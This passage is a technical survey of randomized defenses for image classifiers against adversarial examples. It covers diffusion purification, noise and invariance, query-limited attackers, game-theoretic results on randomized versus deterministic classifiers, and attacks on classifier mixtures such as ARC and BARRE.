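Kassis and colleagues argue that the division between vulnerable and robust purifications can change during an attack. The diffusion model's output depends on the image it receives, so an attacker who changes the image also changes what each purification produces. Kassis and colleagues prove that averaging exact gradients estimates the direction that makes wrong labels more likely across all purifications. In their view, an attacker who follows accurate gradients can therefore make robust purifications vulnerable.

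This is true, but it doesn't refute the argument for selection. Wang and colleagues define the vulnerable group by the best possible perturbation, so the group stays the same even though the purifications that fail change during the attack. The proof also concerns the direction of a single step, and an attack that follows that direction can still end at a compromise perturbation that fools fewer purifications than the best one would.

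Kassis and colleagues ran a more informative experiment. Because DiffHammer's original code computed faulty gradients, they rebuilt DiffHammer and DiffAttack with correct ones. They then compared the two with an ordinary attack that averages exact gradients. Each attack ran for up to 100 steps, with ten purifications per step, on 256 CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack with repaired gradients | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, worst of ten | GDMP, majority vote |
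|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Under majority vote, DiffHammer beat ordinary averaging on DiffPure by 1.17 points, or 3 images. It did worse on GDMP, where 65 images survived DiffHammer and 43 survived ordinary averaging. Under the worst-of-ten score, DiffHammer did better on DiffPure, with 26 images surviving compared with 44 for ordinary averaging.

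Kassis and colleagues call the GDMP result significantly worse but attribute the worst-of-ten differences to random variation. If the attacks had used separate sets of images, the 18-image gap on DiffPure would be about 2.3 standard errors and the 22-image gap on GDMP about 2.4. These values are too close to justify calling one gap significant and the other random. The attacks actually used the same images, so a list of which images survived each attack would allow a better test.

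### Which parts of the argument survive

The case for selection fails under majority vote, because the attacker has to fool most purifications. Ignoring some makes sense only if the vulnerable ones are a majority. Ordinary averaging also did about as well as selection on DiffPure and much better on GDMP, so its direction was clearly useful. However, if the rebuilt attack kept grafting, part of the gap on GDMP could come from grafting's less accurate gradient rather than from selection. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, grafting weakened the attack on GDMP by about 3 points of average accuracy.

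Selection is more plausible under the worst-of-ten score because one error is enough for the attack to succeed. An attacker can give up on the purifications that are hard to attack and raise the error rate on the rest, which fits the result on DiffPure. On GDMP, though, 20 images survived DiffHammer and 18 survived ordinary averaging, so the advantage isn't general. Each image also had up to 1,000 chances to produce an error during the attack, so even a small rise in the error rate could have produced the gap on DiffPure.

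The average score hasn't been tested with repaired gradients. DiffHammer's lead of about 10 points over PGD on DiffPure comes from the original code, and Kassis and colleagues didn't report this score. A perturbation that fools the whole vulnerable group would by definition achieve the best average score, so measuring that score with repaired gradients would be the most direct test of whether selection finds such a perturbation.

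### An attacker who knows the noise

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much protection the randomness provides by revealing it to the attacker, which goes beyond a normal white-box attack. They used a smaller diffusion model in the DiffPure design and attacked 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with 20 PGD steps at a budget of 8 levels. When the noise was unknown, the attack averaged gradients over ten draws per step.

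| What the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither source of noise | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All the noise | 16.80% |

Knowing only the initial noise barely helped the attacker, but knowing all the noise lowered accuracy by 30 points. A version with deterministic denoising lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defense relies mainly on randomness to keep attackers from finding the most effective direction, and that it removes perturbations only weakly.

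Part of the 30-point gap comes from a weak attack. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, an attacker who didn't know the noise lowered accuracy to 41.02%. But some of the gap would probably remain even with a perfect attack, because fooling one known purification is easier than fooling most of them. In the two-purification example with a hard threshold, an attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, while one who doesn't can succeed at most half the time.

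Liu and colleagues also gave the attacker 128 fixed sets of noise and averaged the gradients over them. The loss rose less along this average direction than along a direction computed for a single known set. They take this as evidence that no single direction works for all the noise, but the test used only one signed gradient step, and an iterative attack might find a better compromise.

### Compression and randomness

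Yuezhang and Wei ran a similar experiment and split robust accuracy into two parts. They count the accuracy that remains when the attacker and the defense use the same fixed noise as genuine robustness, and attribute the rest to randomness. On CIFAR-10, PGD left 71.9% accuracy with fresh noise, 59.3% with EOT and 23.7% with fixed noise. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4 levels and BPDA gradients, the figures were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%.

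The residual also includes any real protection that comes from the attacker not knowing the random draw, so their description of it as gradient masking that EOT cannot remove is too strong. The fixed-noise score may also overstate robustness, especially on ImageNet, where BPDA's approximate gradients may have missed adversarial examples.

Yuezhang and Wei explain the fixed-noise robustness by compression. They add small random perturbations to an image and measure how far apart the purified versions are, relative to the original distances. A compression rate of 0.2 means that purification shrinks these distances to a fifth, so the classifier receives a much smaller perturbation. Combining this rate with the smallest perturbations that fool the undefended classifier gave fairly accurate predictions for three versions of the purifier:

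| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random denoising | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Random denoising, no initial noise | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Deterministic denoising | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The two overestimates may arise because the compression rate comes from random perturbations, while an attacker can look for directions that shrink less.

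Fresh noise spreads the purified images out. Versions of the same image lay about 1.0 from their center before purification. Afterward, they lay 3.3 from it with fresh noise but only 0.24 with fixed noise. This helps explain why a perturbation computed for one set of noise transfers so poorly to another. When Yuezhang and Wei tested such perturbations on a different fixed set, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.4%.

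Their measurements also help show whether gradients from different purifications conflict. Perturbations computed for two different sets of noise were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.082 and a standard deviation of 0.071. If that spread is across images, strongly opposed pairs like the one in the two-purification example must be rare. EOT raised the correlation with the perturbation for a particular set of noise to 0.17. If the perturbations scatter evenly around a shared direction, averaging ten would give a correlation of about 0.20, and no number of draws could raise it above $\sqrt{0.082}$, about 0.29. On this evidence, averaging weakens the attack on any one purification but still gives a direction that helps against most of them.

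## Why robustness fades when the model learns to ignore the randomness

The defender's training method partly determines how well gradients from different draws agree. Most networks lose accuracy when a defense blurs their inputs or adds noise, so designers usually fine-tune them on randomized images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training also removes the protection the randomness was meant to provide.

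### Invariance to the defense

Let F be the classifier and $t_\theta$ a transformation with random parameters θ. Gao and colleagues call F invariant to the defense's randomness if

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } x.$$

If F is invariant to the random transformation for every input x, it is also invariant for attacked images. A perturbation that fools F without the transformation then also fools it on every random draw, so the attacker can ignore the defense.

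This argument is sound, but it only compares the defended classifier with the same fine-tuned F without the transformation. F may still be more robust than the network was before fine-tuning, since training on noisy images may itself make a network more robust. Real networks are also only approximately invariant, so Gao and colleagues studied a simple case in which invariance increases gradually.

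### A one-dimensional example

Each input is a single number x. Its label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and x is normally distributed with mean y and variance 1. The best undefended classifier returns the sign of x. An attacker can move x by up to ε = 0.5, and always moves it toward the other class.

The defense adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1. Because this shifts the inputs by 1 on average, the old decision boundary at 0 is now in the wrong place. Retraining moves it to 1, and a majority vote over many draws then cancels the remaining noise. For a boundary at k, the share of all inputs that the noisy classifier gets right under attack is

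$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{k-\varepsilon}{\sqrt 2}\right)+\Phi\left(\frac{2-k-\varepsilon}{\sqrt 2}\right)\right].$$

Setting ε to 0 gives the clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues divide the accuracy under attack by the clean accuracy, so their robust accuracy covers only inputs that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, all inputs | Accuracy under attack, inputs first labeled correctly |
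|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |
| Noise, old boundary | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.857 |
| Noise, retrained boundary | 0.760 | 0.638 | 0.839 |
| Noise, retrained boundary, majority vote | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |

Over all inputs, the noise lowers accuracy under attack from 0.69 to 0.61, retraining recovers part of the loss, and voting recovers the rest. In the last column, however, the noise seems to add robustness, while retraining and voting seem to remove it. This happens because the score in that column leaves out inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. The noise makes the classifier fail on many inputs near the boundary, and the inputs that remain are harder to attack.

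The calculation also uses the same random draw before and after the attack. If the defense makes a fresh draw for the attacked input, as a deployed one would, the conditional scores for the two noisy classifiers without voting fall to about 0.75 and 0.72, both well below the undefended 0.82. Adding exactly 1 to every input, without retraining, raises the conditional score to 0.84, so the apparent gain doesn't require randomness.

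For budgets above 1, noise raises accuracy over all inputs. With ε = 1.5, accuracy is 0.31 without the defense, 0.39 with noise and 0.36 after retraining, but all three are below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### What the theorem adds

Gao and colleagues extend the example to a theorem with four assumptions:

- The defended classifier returns the sign of x + θ − k.
- Training changes only the boundary k.
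- The defense takes a majority vote only after training, and uses a large number of votes.
- Both σ and ε equal 1.

Invariance here is the probability that the defended classifier agrees with the undefended one. A proof shows that as k approaches 1, invariance and clean accuracy strictly increase while robust accuracy strictly decreases. Voting continues all three trends until the defended classifier matches the undefended one.

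With ε = 1, however, the two terms in the formula above always add up to 1, so accuracy over all inputs under attack is 0.5 for every k. Robust accuracy as Gao and colleagues define it is then simply

$$\frac{0.5}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

Robust accuracy on this measure falls because clean accuracy rises, even though the defense classifies exactly as many inputs correctly under attack as before. A classifier that always answers 1 would have perfect robust accuracy by the same measure, with a clean accuracy of 50%. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a defender loses anything by retraining. The part of the result that doesn't depend on the scoring rule is the end point, where a perfectly invariant defense is no better than the undefended classifier.

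### Fine-tuning real networks

Gao and colleagues tested the trade-off on Imagenette with a network that had 96.9% clean accuracy. They used two defenses, each of which took a majority vote over 500 random draws. One was a reduced version of BaRT with up to six transformations, including blurring, swirling and reducing the number of brightness levels. The other added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. They attacked each defense before and after fine-tuning the network on randomized images for 30 epochs. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels.

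With BaRT, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Much of the robustness disappeared early, before the network had recovered most of its accuracy. With noise of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never worked before fine-tuning but worked much more often afterward.

These attacks used 200 steps of APGD without averaging over draws. Gao and colleagues reason that the attack's strength doesn't matter because they used the same attack before and after fine-tuning. But an attack without averaging is probably weaker against a network whose gradients vary a lot between draws, and they are more likely to vary that much before fine-tuning. The robustness measured before fine-tuning may therefore have been too high, which would make the drop look larger than it was.

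Another experiment on CIFAR-10 reduced this problem by averaging 20 draws at each of 100 steps. The attack was again targeted, and success rates excluded images that the network already gave the target label.

| Noise | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
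| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

The attacks became more successful after fine-tuning, but the networks they had failed against were nearly useless. At a noise level of 1, accuracy before fine-tuning was about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The attack may have failed there because the noise obscured the image, leaving the attacker little influence over the label. At the three higher noise levels, clean accuracy before fine-tuning was below 15%, so robust accuracy over all images was too, since it can't exceed clean accuracy.

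The last column also shows that fine-tuning didn't remove all protection. If it had, targeted attacks at this budget should have succeeded almost every time, as they usually do against ordinary networks. A stronger attack might raise these figures, but smoothing can leave some real robustness. Lucas and colleagues attribute the robustness of randomized smoothing to combining predictions for several points near the image, which works equally well with fixed noise. In the one-dimensional example, voting restores the original classifier exactly, but in a deep network it can produce a smoother one.

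### Consistent labels with different gradients

Gao and colleagues advise designers to separate robustness from variation in the model's answers. They suggest dividing a task into independent parts that an attack has to defeat separately. Separating robustness from variation is possible in principle because a classifier can give an unmodified image the same label on every draw and still have different weaknesses each time.

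The earlier defense randomly picks one of two classifiers, with margins of $0.9-\delta_1$ and $0.9-\delta_2$. Both classify the original image correctly, but their gradients are at right angles. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can fool either classifier but not both, so half of all queries still get the right label. This doesn't contradict the invariance argument, because the two classifiers disagree on the attacked image.

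Diffusion purification behaves somewhat like this. Gao and colleagues predicted that DiffPure would follow their trade-off, since it adds noise and then removes it. If the removal were perfect, they argued, attacking the whole defense would be equivalent to attacking the classifier alone. They lacked the computing power to test this, but they suspected that the original evaluation had used too few steps and draws. Later attacks confirmed that DiffPure's published robustness was too high, though the main cause was faulty gradients.

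DiffPure is not perfectly invariant, however, and it has kept some robustness. Yuezhang and Wei measured clean accuracy of about 86% with either fresh or fixed noise. The changes the purifier made to one image under different noise draws had an average correlation of only 0.22. With the noise fixed, its changes to slightly different versions of the image had a correlation of 0.93. The classifier can recognize most of the purified images even though they differ substantially, so attack directions could differ too.

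*DRIFT* tries to keep labels consistent while making gradients differ. It places four small filters in front of a frozen classifier and trains them to preserve its predictions, with penalties for similar gradients. On four ImageNet networks, the penalties raised accuracy under PGD with EOT from between 3% and 10% to between 48% and 57%, at a budget of 4 levels.

The accompanying theorem limits how well a perturbation computed on one filter transfers to the others, but EOT computes its perturbation on all of them. If four gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their average has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so a step along it is half as effective against each filter as a step aimed at that filter alone. Accuracy also kept falling as the attack averaged more draws, so the reported figures are probably too high.

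*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. The researchers froze an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and trained small added modules, called adapters, to handle Gaussian noise. They also trained another network with the same modules and noise from the beginning.

| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean cosine between gradients on two draws |
|---|---|---|
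| Adversarial training, no noise | 46.99% | Not applicable |
| Noise at prediction only | 39.04% | 0.43 |
| Noise throughout training | 45.95% | 0.51 |
| Frozen network with adapters | 69.99% | 0.001 |

The first three rows fit the reinterpreted Gaussian example. Adding noise without retraining lowered accuracy over all images, and training with the noise recovered most of the loss but gave no advantage over using no noise. The adapters may be an exception, because their gradients on different draws were nearly at right angles even though their clean accuracy was 82.97%, close to the 84.21% of the network trained with noise throughout.

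But gradients this inconsistent are also very hard to average. If they have similar lengths, a mean cosine of 0.001 implies that a step based on 30 draws achieves about 17% of what a step along the exact mean gradient would. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 74.90% with 5 draws to 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30, and hadn't leveled off. With the noise switched off, the network scored 37.38% under AutoAttack. The true robustness of the noisy version could therefore be far below 70%.

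The final version of the defense also smooths the noisy image with 50 passes of a filter. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 79.57%, and more draws made little difference. An attack that ignored the noise and treated the filter as the identity function in the backward pass reduced accuracy to 75.81%, and Square Attack reduced it to 75.69%. Both were stronger than PGD with exact gradients, so PGD had missed adversarial examples within the budget. This suggests that the defense's gradients are a poor guide for PGD, although Ye and colleagues see the similar results of different attacks as support for the defense.

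### Attackers with few queries

In a plain-language account of their work, Gao and colleagues make an exception for attackers who can send only a limited number of queries to a remote service. Such an attacker may run out of queries before averaging away the noise. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reports that even small noise is effective against eight such attacks, although it would do little against a white-box attacker.

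Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyzed how the cost depends on the defender's noise level ν and the distance μ that the attacker moves the image between queries. Their upper bound on the number of queries is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu}+\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\right)^2.$$

Noise twice as large as the attacker's step raises this bound to about 15 times its value without noise. The attacker can take larger steps, but this worsens the gradient estimate. Increasing the step μ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rates of two attacks on ImageNet from about 5% to 23% and 26%.

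Against query-based attacks, training on noisy images helps the defender. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the network to stay accurate under larger noise, which let them add more noise to each query. Adding noise to an adversarially trained network also raised its accuracy under Square Attack by up to 23.1 points. But the protection depends on limiting what the attacker learns. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to infer the transformation from queries, then average over it on a local copy.

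### Invariance as the basis of a guarantee

Gao and colleagues' other exception is the mathematical guarantee of randomized smoothing, which applies to one decision at a time. In the two-class case, if a classifier gives the winning label to a share p of noisy copies, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the guaranteed radius, in ℓ2 length, is

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For the one-dimensional classifier with its boundary at 0, suppose x = 0.8 and the noise has mean 0 and σ = 1. About 79% of noisy copies are positive, and the formula gives r = 0.8, exactly the distance to the boundary. The defender is using the noise to measure robustness that the decision already has. In practice, the defender estimates p from many copies and uses a cautious lower limit on it.

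Training the network to give noisy copies of an image the same label raises p and so enlarges the guaranteed radius. *DRIFT* cites smoothing results that certify 56% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 20% at a radius of 3. Its own defense scored 65% and 27% at the same radii, but those figures were measured against PGD with EOT and, unlike the certified ones, could fall under a stronger attack.

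## Whether a randomized classifier can beat every deterministic one

If the possible draws have different weaknesses, an attacker who can't predict the draw has to choose which ones to fool. Several research groups have used game theory to work out how much this helps the defender, and their results seem to conflict. Some favor randomized classifiers, while others imply that a deterministic classifier can always do as well. The theorems rest on different assumptions about the penalty for attacking, the number of classes and, above all, which deterministic classifiers the defender can choose from.

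### The game

The defender moves first and picks a mixture μ, which is a set of classifiers with a probability for each. The attacker knows μ and chooses a perturbation δ for each image. Only then does the defense draw the classifier f that labels the image. The attacker tries to maximize the adversarial risk, and the defender tries to minimize it:

$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S}\; \Pr_{f \sim \mu}\big(f(x+\delta) \ne y\big)\right].$$

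The game is zero-sum because the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The risk is one minus the single-draw robust accuracy under the best possible attack, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can retry.

The smallest example has one image and two classifiers, A and B. Perturbation a fools only A, and perturbation b fools only B.

| Defender's choice | Attacker uses a | Attacker uses b |
|---|---|---|
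| Always A | Wrong | Right |
| Always B | Right | Wrong |
| A or B with equal probability | Wrong half the time | Wrong half the time |

Since the attacker knows the defender's choice, each classifier used alone has a risk of 1. The even mixture has a risk of 1/2.

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own. It is pure if both players make a fixed choice, and mixed if they choose at random. This game has no pure equilibrium. If the attacker uses a, the defender switches to B, then the attacker switches to b, and so on. In the mixed equilibrium, both players flip a fair coin.

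But a defender who also had a classifier C that withstands both perturbations would use C alone. The theorems disagree mostly because they assume different things about whether such a classifier exists and whether the defender is allowed to use it.

### Theorems that favor randomness

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a two-class game in which the attacker incurs a penalty, either a fixed amount λ for each image changed or an amount that grows with the size of the change. They proved that this game has no pure equilibrium. Because of the penalty, the attacker changes only images that can cross the decision boundary. The defender can then reverse the labels in a strip along the boundary, which gives the attacker a reason to change the attack. Without the penalty, a pure equilibrium can exist. For example,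 if the two classes form overlapping bell curves, the attacker pushes every point toward the boundary, and the defender gains nothing by moving the boundary.

Pinot and colleagues also proved that the defender can improve on any deterministic classifier by mixing it with the best response to the optimal attack against it. With a fixed penalty per image, the probability α of using the original classifier must exceed both λ and 1 − λ.

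The improvement comes from giving the added classifier a probability, 1 − α, that is less than λ. The penalty for an attack that fools only this classifier is then larger than the attacker's gain, so the defender benefits from the classifier's strengths and the attacker has no reason to exploit its weaknesses. As λ approaches zero, α has to approach 1 and the guaranteed improvement vanishes. Standard robustness tests don't penalize the attacker, so the theorem doesn't show that randomness helps in those tests.

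Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, dropped the penalty and let the attacker randomize too. They showed that, for a bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, the lowest risk the defender can guarantee equals the highest risk the attacker can force without seeing the mixture. Approximate mixed equilibria therefore always exist, and an exact one exists if the defender has finitely many classifiers. They also showed that an attacker who knows the mixture gains nothing by randomizing, so one well-chosen perturbation per image is enough.

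This theorem allows the best strategy to be random but doesn't require it, as an example from Meunier and colleagues shows. Half of the data lie at 0 on a line and have the label −1. The other half have the label +1 and are split evenly between the positions −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. The example mixes two classifiers, one that answers +1 only to the left of −1/2 and one that answers +1 only to the right of 1/2. Each has a risk of 1 on its own, and their even mixture has a risk of 3/4. A deterministic classifier that always answers −1 has a risk of only 1/2.

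### When a mixture beats its members

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly how much a mixture gains over its members. For each image, they add up the probabilities of all the classifiers that the attacker could fool one at a time. They then subtract the largest total probability that a single perturbation can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a coin game with the same structure as the example of A and B. The risk is then

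$$R(\mu) = \text{average risk of the members} - \text{average gap}.$$

A mixture beats its best member exactly when the average gap is larger than the members' average risk minus their lowest risk. For A and B, the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If the classifiers' decision boundaries are parallel, a perturbation that crosses the farthest reachable boundary also crosses the nearer ones, so the gap is zero and the mixture cannot beat its best member.

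Gnecco Heredia and colleagues surround a single data point with infinitely many linear classifiers, each of which fails only at its own perturbation. Each classifier has an adversarial risk of 1, but an even mixture of all of them has a risk of 0. A deterministic classifier outside the family also achieves a risk of 0 by always predicting that point's label.

For a mixture of two classifiers, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* gives a simple rule that holds for any number of classes. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the risks of the two classifiers, and p the share of images on which the attacker can fool either one but not both together. The even mixture has risk

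$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_1+\eta_2-p),$$

and it beats the better classifier only if $p > |\eta_1-\eta_2|$. Otherwise the defender should use the better classifier alone. With risks of 50% and 60% and p = 20%, the mixture's risk is 45%. If the weaker classifier's risk were 80%, the mixture's would be 55%, and the defender would do better without it. An uneven mixture of two classifiers is never the only best choice.

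The same paper proves limits for larger mixtures. If M classifiers have risks $\eta_1 \le \dots \le \eta_M$, then every mixture of them satisfies

$$\min_k \frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\le\; R(\mu) \;\le\; \eta_M.$$

A mixture of five classifiers, each with a risk of 58%, could therefore have a risk of 11.6% at best, and only if no perturbation fooled two of them at once. Perturbations often transfer between networks, so real mixtures have a much higher risk.

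### With two classes, a deterministic classifier can do as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved that, with two classes, for every randomized classifier there is a deterministic one with equal or lower risk. Suppose the classes are 0 and 1, and h(x) is the probability that the randomized classifier outputs 1. For any threshold α, they define a deterministic classifier that outputs 1 whenever h(x) is above α.

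Suppose an image's true label is 0 and the attacker can raise h to at most 0.7. The randomized classifier is wrong 70% of the time. The same perturbation fools every deterministic classifier with a threshold below 0.7, and no perturbation fools the others, so a threshold picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would also fail 70% of the time. The argument for images with label 1 is similar. The risk of a mixture of finitely many classifiers therefore equals the average risk over all thresholds, and at least one threshold does no worse than the mixture.

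In the example on a line, the even mixture outputs +1 half the time near −1 and 1, and never near 0. Thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier that outputs +1 near both points and has risk 1. Higher thresholds give the classifier that always outputs −1, which has risk 1/2. The average of these two risks is 3/4, the same as the mixture's risk.

The deterministic counterpart of a mixture of several networks is a weighted vote. The counterpart of a defense that adds noise to its input is a form of randomized smoothing whose cutoff may differ from one half.

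This result is compatible with the theorems that favor randomness, because the deterministic counterpart may lie outside the family of classifiers the defender started with. In another example from the 2023 paper, with four data points in a plane, no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an even mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of 1/4. By the threshold theorem, at least one of two deterministic rules does as well as the mixture. One rule answers 1 if either classifier does, and the other answers 1 only if both do. A rule that matches the mixture has a risk of at most 1/4, so it can't be linear.

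Mixing several classifiers therefore gives no advantage if the defender's family already contains all such "either" and "both" combinations. The family of all possible classifiers contains them, but a family of fixed-size networks generally doesn't. A vote over M networks amounts to a larger network that takes M times as much computation, while a random mixture runs only one network per image. So randomness can save computation even when it can't lower the best possible risk.

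### With more classes, randomness can be necessary

The threshold argument fails with three or more classes, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues credit *The multimarginal optimal transport formulation of adversarial multiclass classification* with the first counterexample. A simple case has three equally common images, each from a different class. The attacker can turn any two of the images into the same input, but not all three.

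A deterministic classifier can be right for only one of the two images that share an input, so it can fully protect only one of the three images. Its risk is therefore 2/3. A randomized classifier can give each of the two possible labels half the time at every shared input. Each image then gets the right label at least half the time, so the risk is 1/2.

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, generalized this to any finite set of data points. Let $q_i$ be the chance that image i keeps its correct label under the best attack, and $w_i$ the image's frequency. The defender maximizes

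$$\sum_i w_i q_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in e} q_i \le 1$$

for every group e of images from different classes that the attacker can turn into the same input. A deterministic classifier has to set each $q_i$ to 0 or 1, while a randomized one can use any value in between.

In their main example, five images from different classes form a ring, and each conflicts only with its two neighbors. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five, so its risk is at least 3/5, while a randomized classifier can lower the risk to 1/2 by protecting every image half the time. With only two classes, conflicts always join images from opposite classes, so they can't form a ring with an odd number of images. The best randomized classifier then has the same risk as the best deterministic one.

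Randomness can help only if the conflicts contain at least one of three patterns:

- a ring of four or more images in which each conflicts only with its neighbors;
- the reverse pattern, in which each image conflicts with all the others except its neighbors;
- a group in which every pair conflicts but no single input is within reach of the whole group.

None of these patterns guarantees an advantage, but the 2025 paper constructs datasets on which randomness lowers the best possible risk by almost 1/2.

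A randomized classifier's risk can be at most 1/2 lower than that of the best deterministic one. A majority vote over many draws gives a wrong label only if single draws are wrong at least about half the time. The vote's risk is therefore at most about twice that of the randomized classifier, and no risk can exceed 1. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) makes such a vote deterministic by fixing its random numbers in advance. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker. A randomized classifier with a risk of 10% should have a deterministic counterpart with a risk of about 20% or less.

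These examples also require pairs of images from different classes that lie within twice the perturbation budget of each other. If there are no such pairs, some deterministic classifier has zero risk. People can usually still label an image after a change of 8 brightness levels, so such pairs are probably rare in ordinary image datasets. The practical case for randomness then depends mostly on the limits of the networks people can train and run in practice.

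### How the first mixture defense failed

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a defense called Boosted Adversarial Training. They trained a robust network with adversarial training, then used ordinary training to fit a helper network to adversarial images computed against the first. In the published results, the defense used the robust network for 80% of queries and the helper for the rest. The researchers attacked it with 100 steps of PGD on the average loss, which they could compute exactly because there were only two networks. At a budget of 8 brightness levels, accuracy was 55% on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 40% and 26%.

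Simple arithmetic casts doubt on the 55%. According to *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, an attacker can fool the helper on every image. On the 42% of images where the robust network holds, the attacker can fool the helper and reduce accuracy to at most 80%. On the other 58%, the attacker can fool the robust network and reduce accuracy to at most 20%. The mixture's robust accuracy is therefore at most

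$$0.42 \times 0.8 + 0.58 \times 0.2 = 45.2\%.$$

Dbouk and Shanbhag explained why PGD had missed these attacks. For two-class linear classifiers, the gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the directions that fool each classifier in the mixture. PGD therefore attacks an "auxiliary" classifier that may not be in the mixture. In the earlier example, where classifiers A and B have margins of $0.9-\delta_1$ and $0.9-\delta_2$, PGD splits the ℓ2 budget of 1 equally between the two directions and fools neither classifier.

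Their own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), works as follows in this example:

1. It spends the whole budget on fooling A, which gives the perturbation (1, 0) and lowers the average accuracy to 50%.
2. It adds just over enough of B's direction to fool B, then rescales the result to the budget. This gives (0.11, 0.99), which fools B but no longer fools A.
3. It accepts the new perturbation because the average accuracy is still 50%.

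Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for two-class linear classifiers that all label the original image correctly, ARC will find an allowed perturbation that fools at least one member if such a perturbation exists. For neural networks, ARC approximates each network as linear near the current image and repeats the procedure in small steps.

They trained new mixtures with the method of Pinot and colleagues, choosing the robust network about 90% of the time. These are the results at a budget of 8 levels, or 4 for ImageNet:

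| Dataset and network | Robust network alone, PGD | Mixture, PGD on the average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

An apparent gain of 11 to 15 points became a loss of 3 to 5. Part of that loss may come from attacking the single network with PGD and the mixture of two networks with ARC. But when Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC throughout and varied the mixing probability, using the robust network alone always gave the best result.

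Running PGD from more random starting points didn't expose the problem. Accuracy was 62.80% with one starting point and 62.95% with ten, even though the extra starts could only raise the average loss. This is consistent with the two-classifier example, where the perturbation with the highest average loss fools neither classifier.

ARC can also miss the best attack. Suppose the margins are $0.6-\delta_1$ and $0.6-\delta_2$ instead. An equal split now fools both classifiers, and PGD on the average loss finds it. The linear version of ARC ends at about (0.54, 0.84), which fools only B. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and keep the more damaging result for each image. Gnecco-Heredia (2023), in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, similarly found that no existing attack on mixtures had both effectiveness and maximality, two desirable properties, and proposed another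 attack, the lattice climber, with guarantees for two-class linear classifiers.

### Mixtures trained against a stronger attack

A mixture can still help if all its members are robust. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, a training method called BARRE starts with one adversarially trained network and adds others in turn. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial images computed against the whole mixture, including itself. The method also adjusts how often the defense picks each network. These are the CIFAR-10 results under ARC, at a budget of 8 levels:

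| Network | One network | Mixture of independently trained networks | BARRE mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, five in each mixture | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, five in each mixture | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, four in each mixture | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

Most of the gain comes from picking at random among networks that each had ordinary adversarial training, and BARRE adds only 0.3 to 1.6 points. The true gains may be smaller, because ARC can miss perturbations that fool several networks at once.

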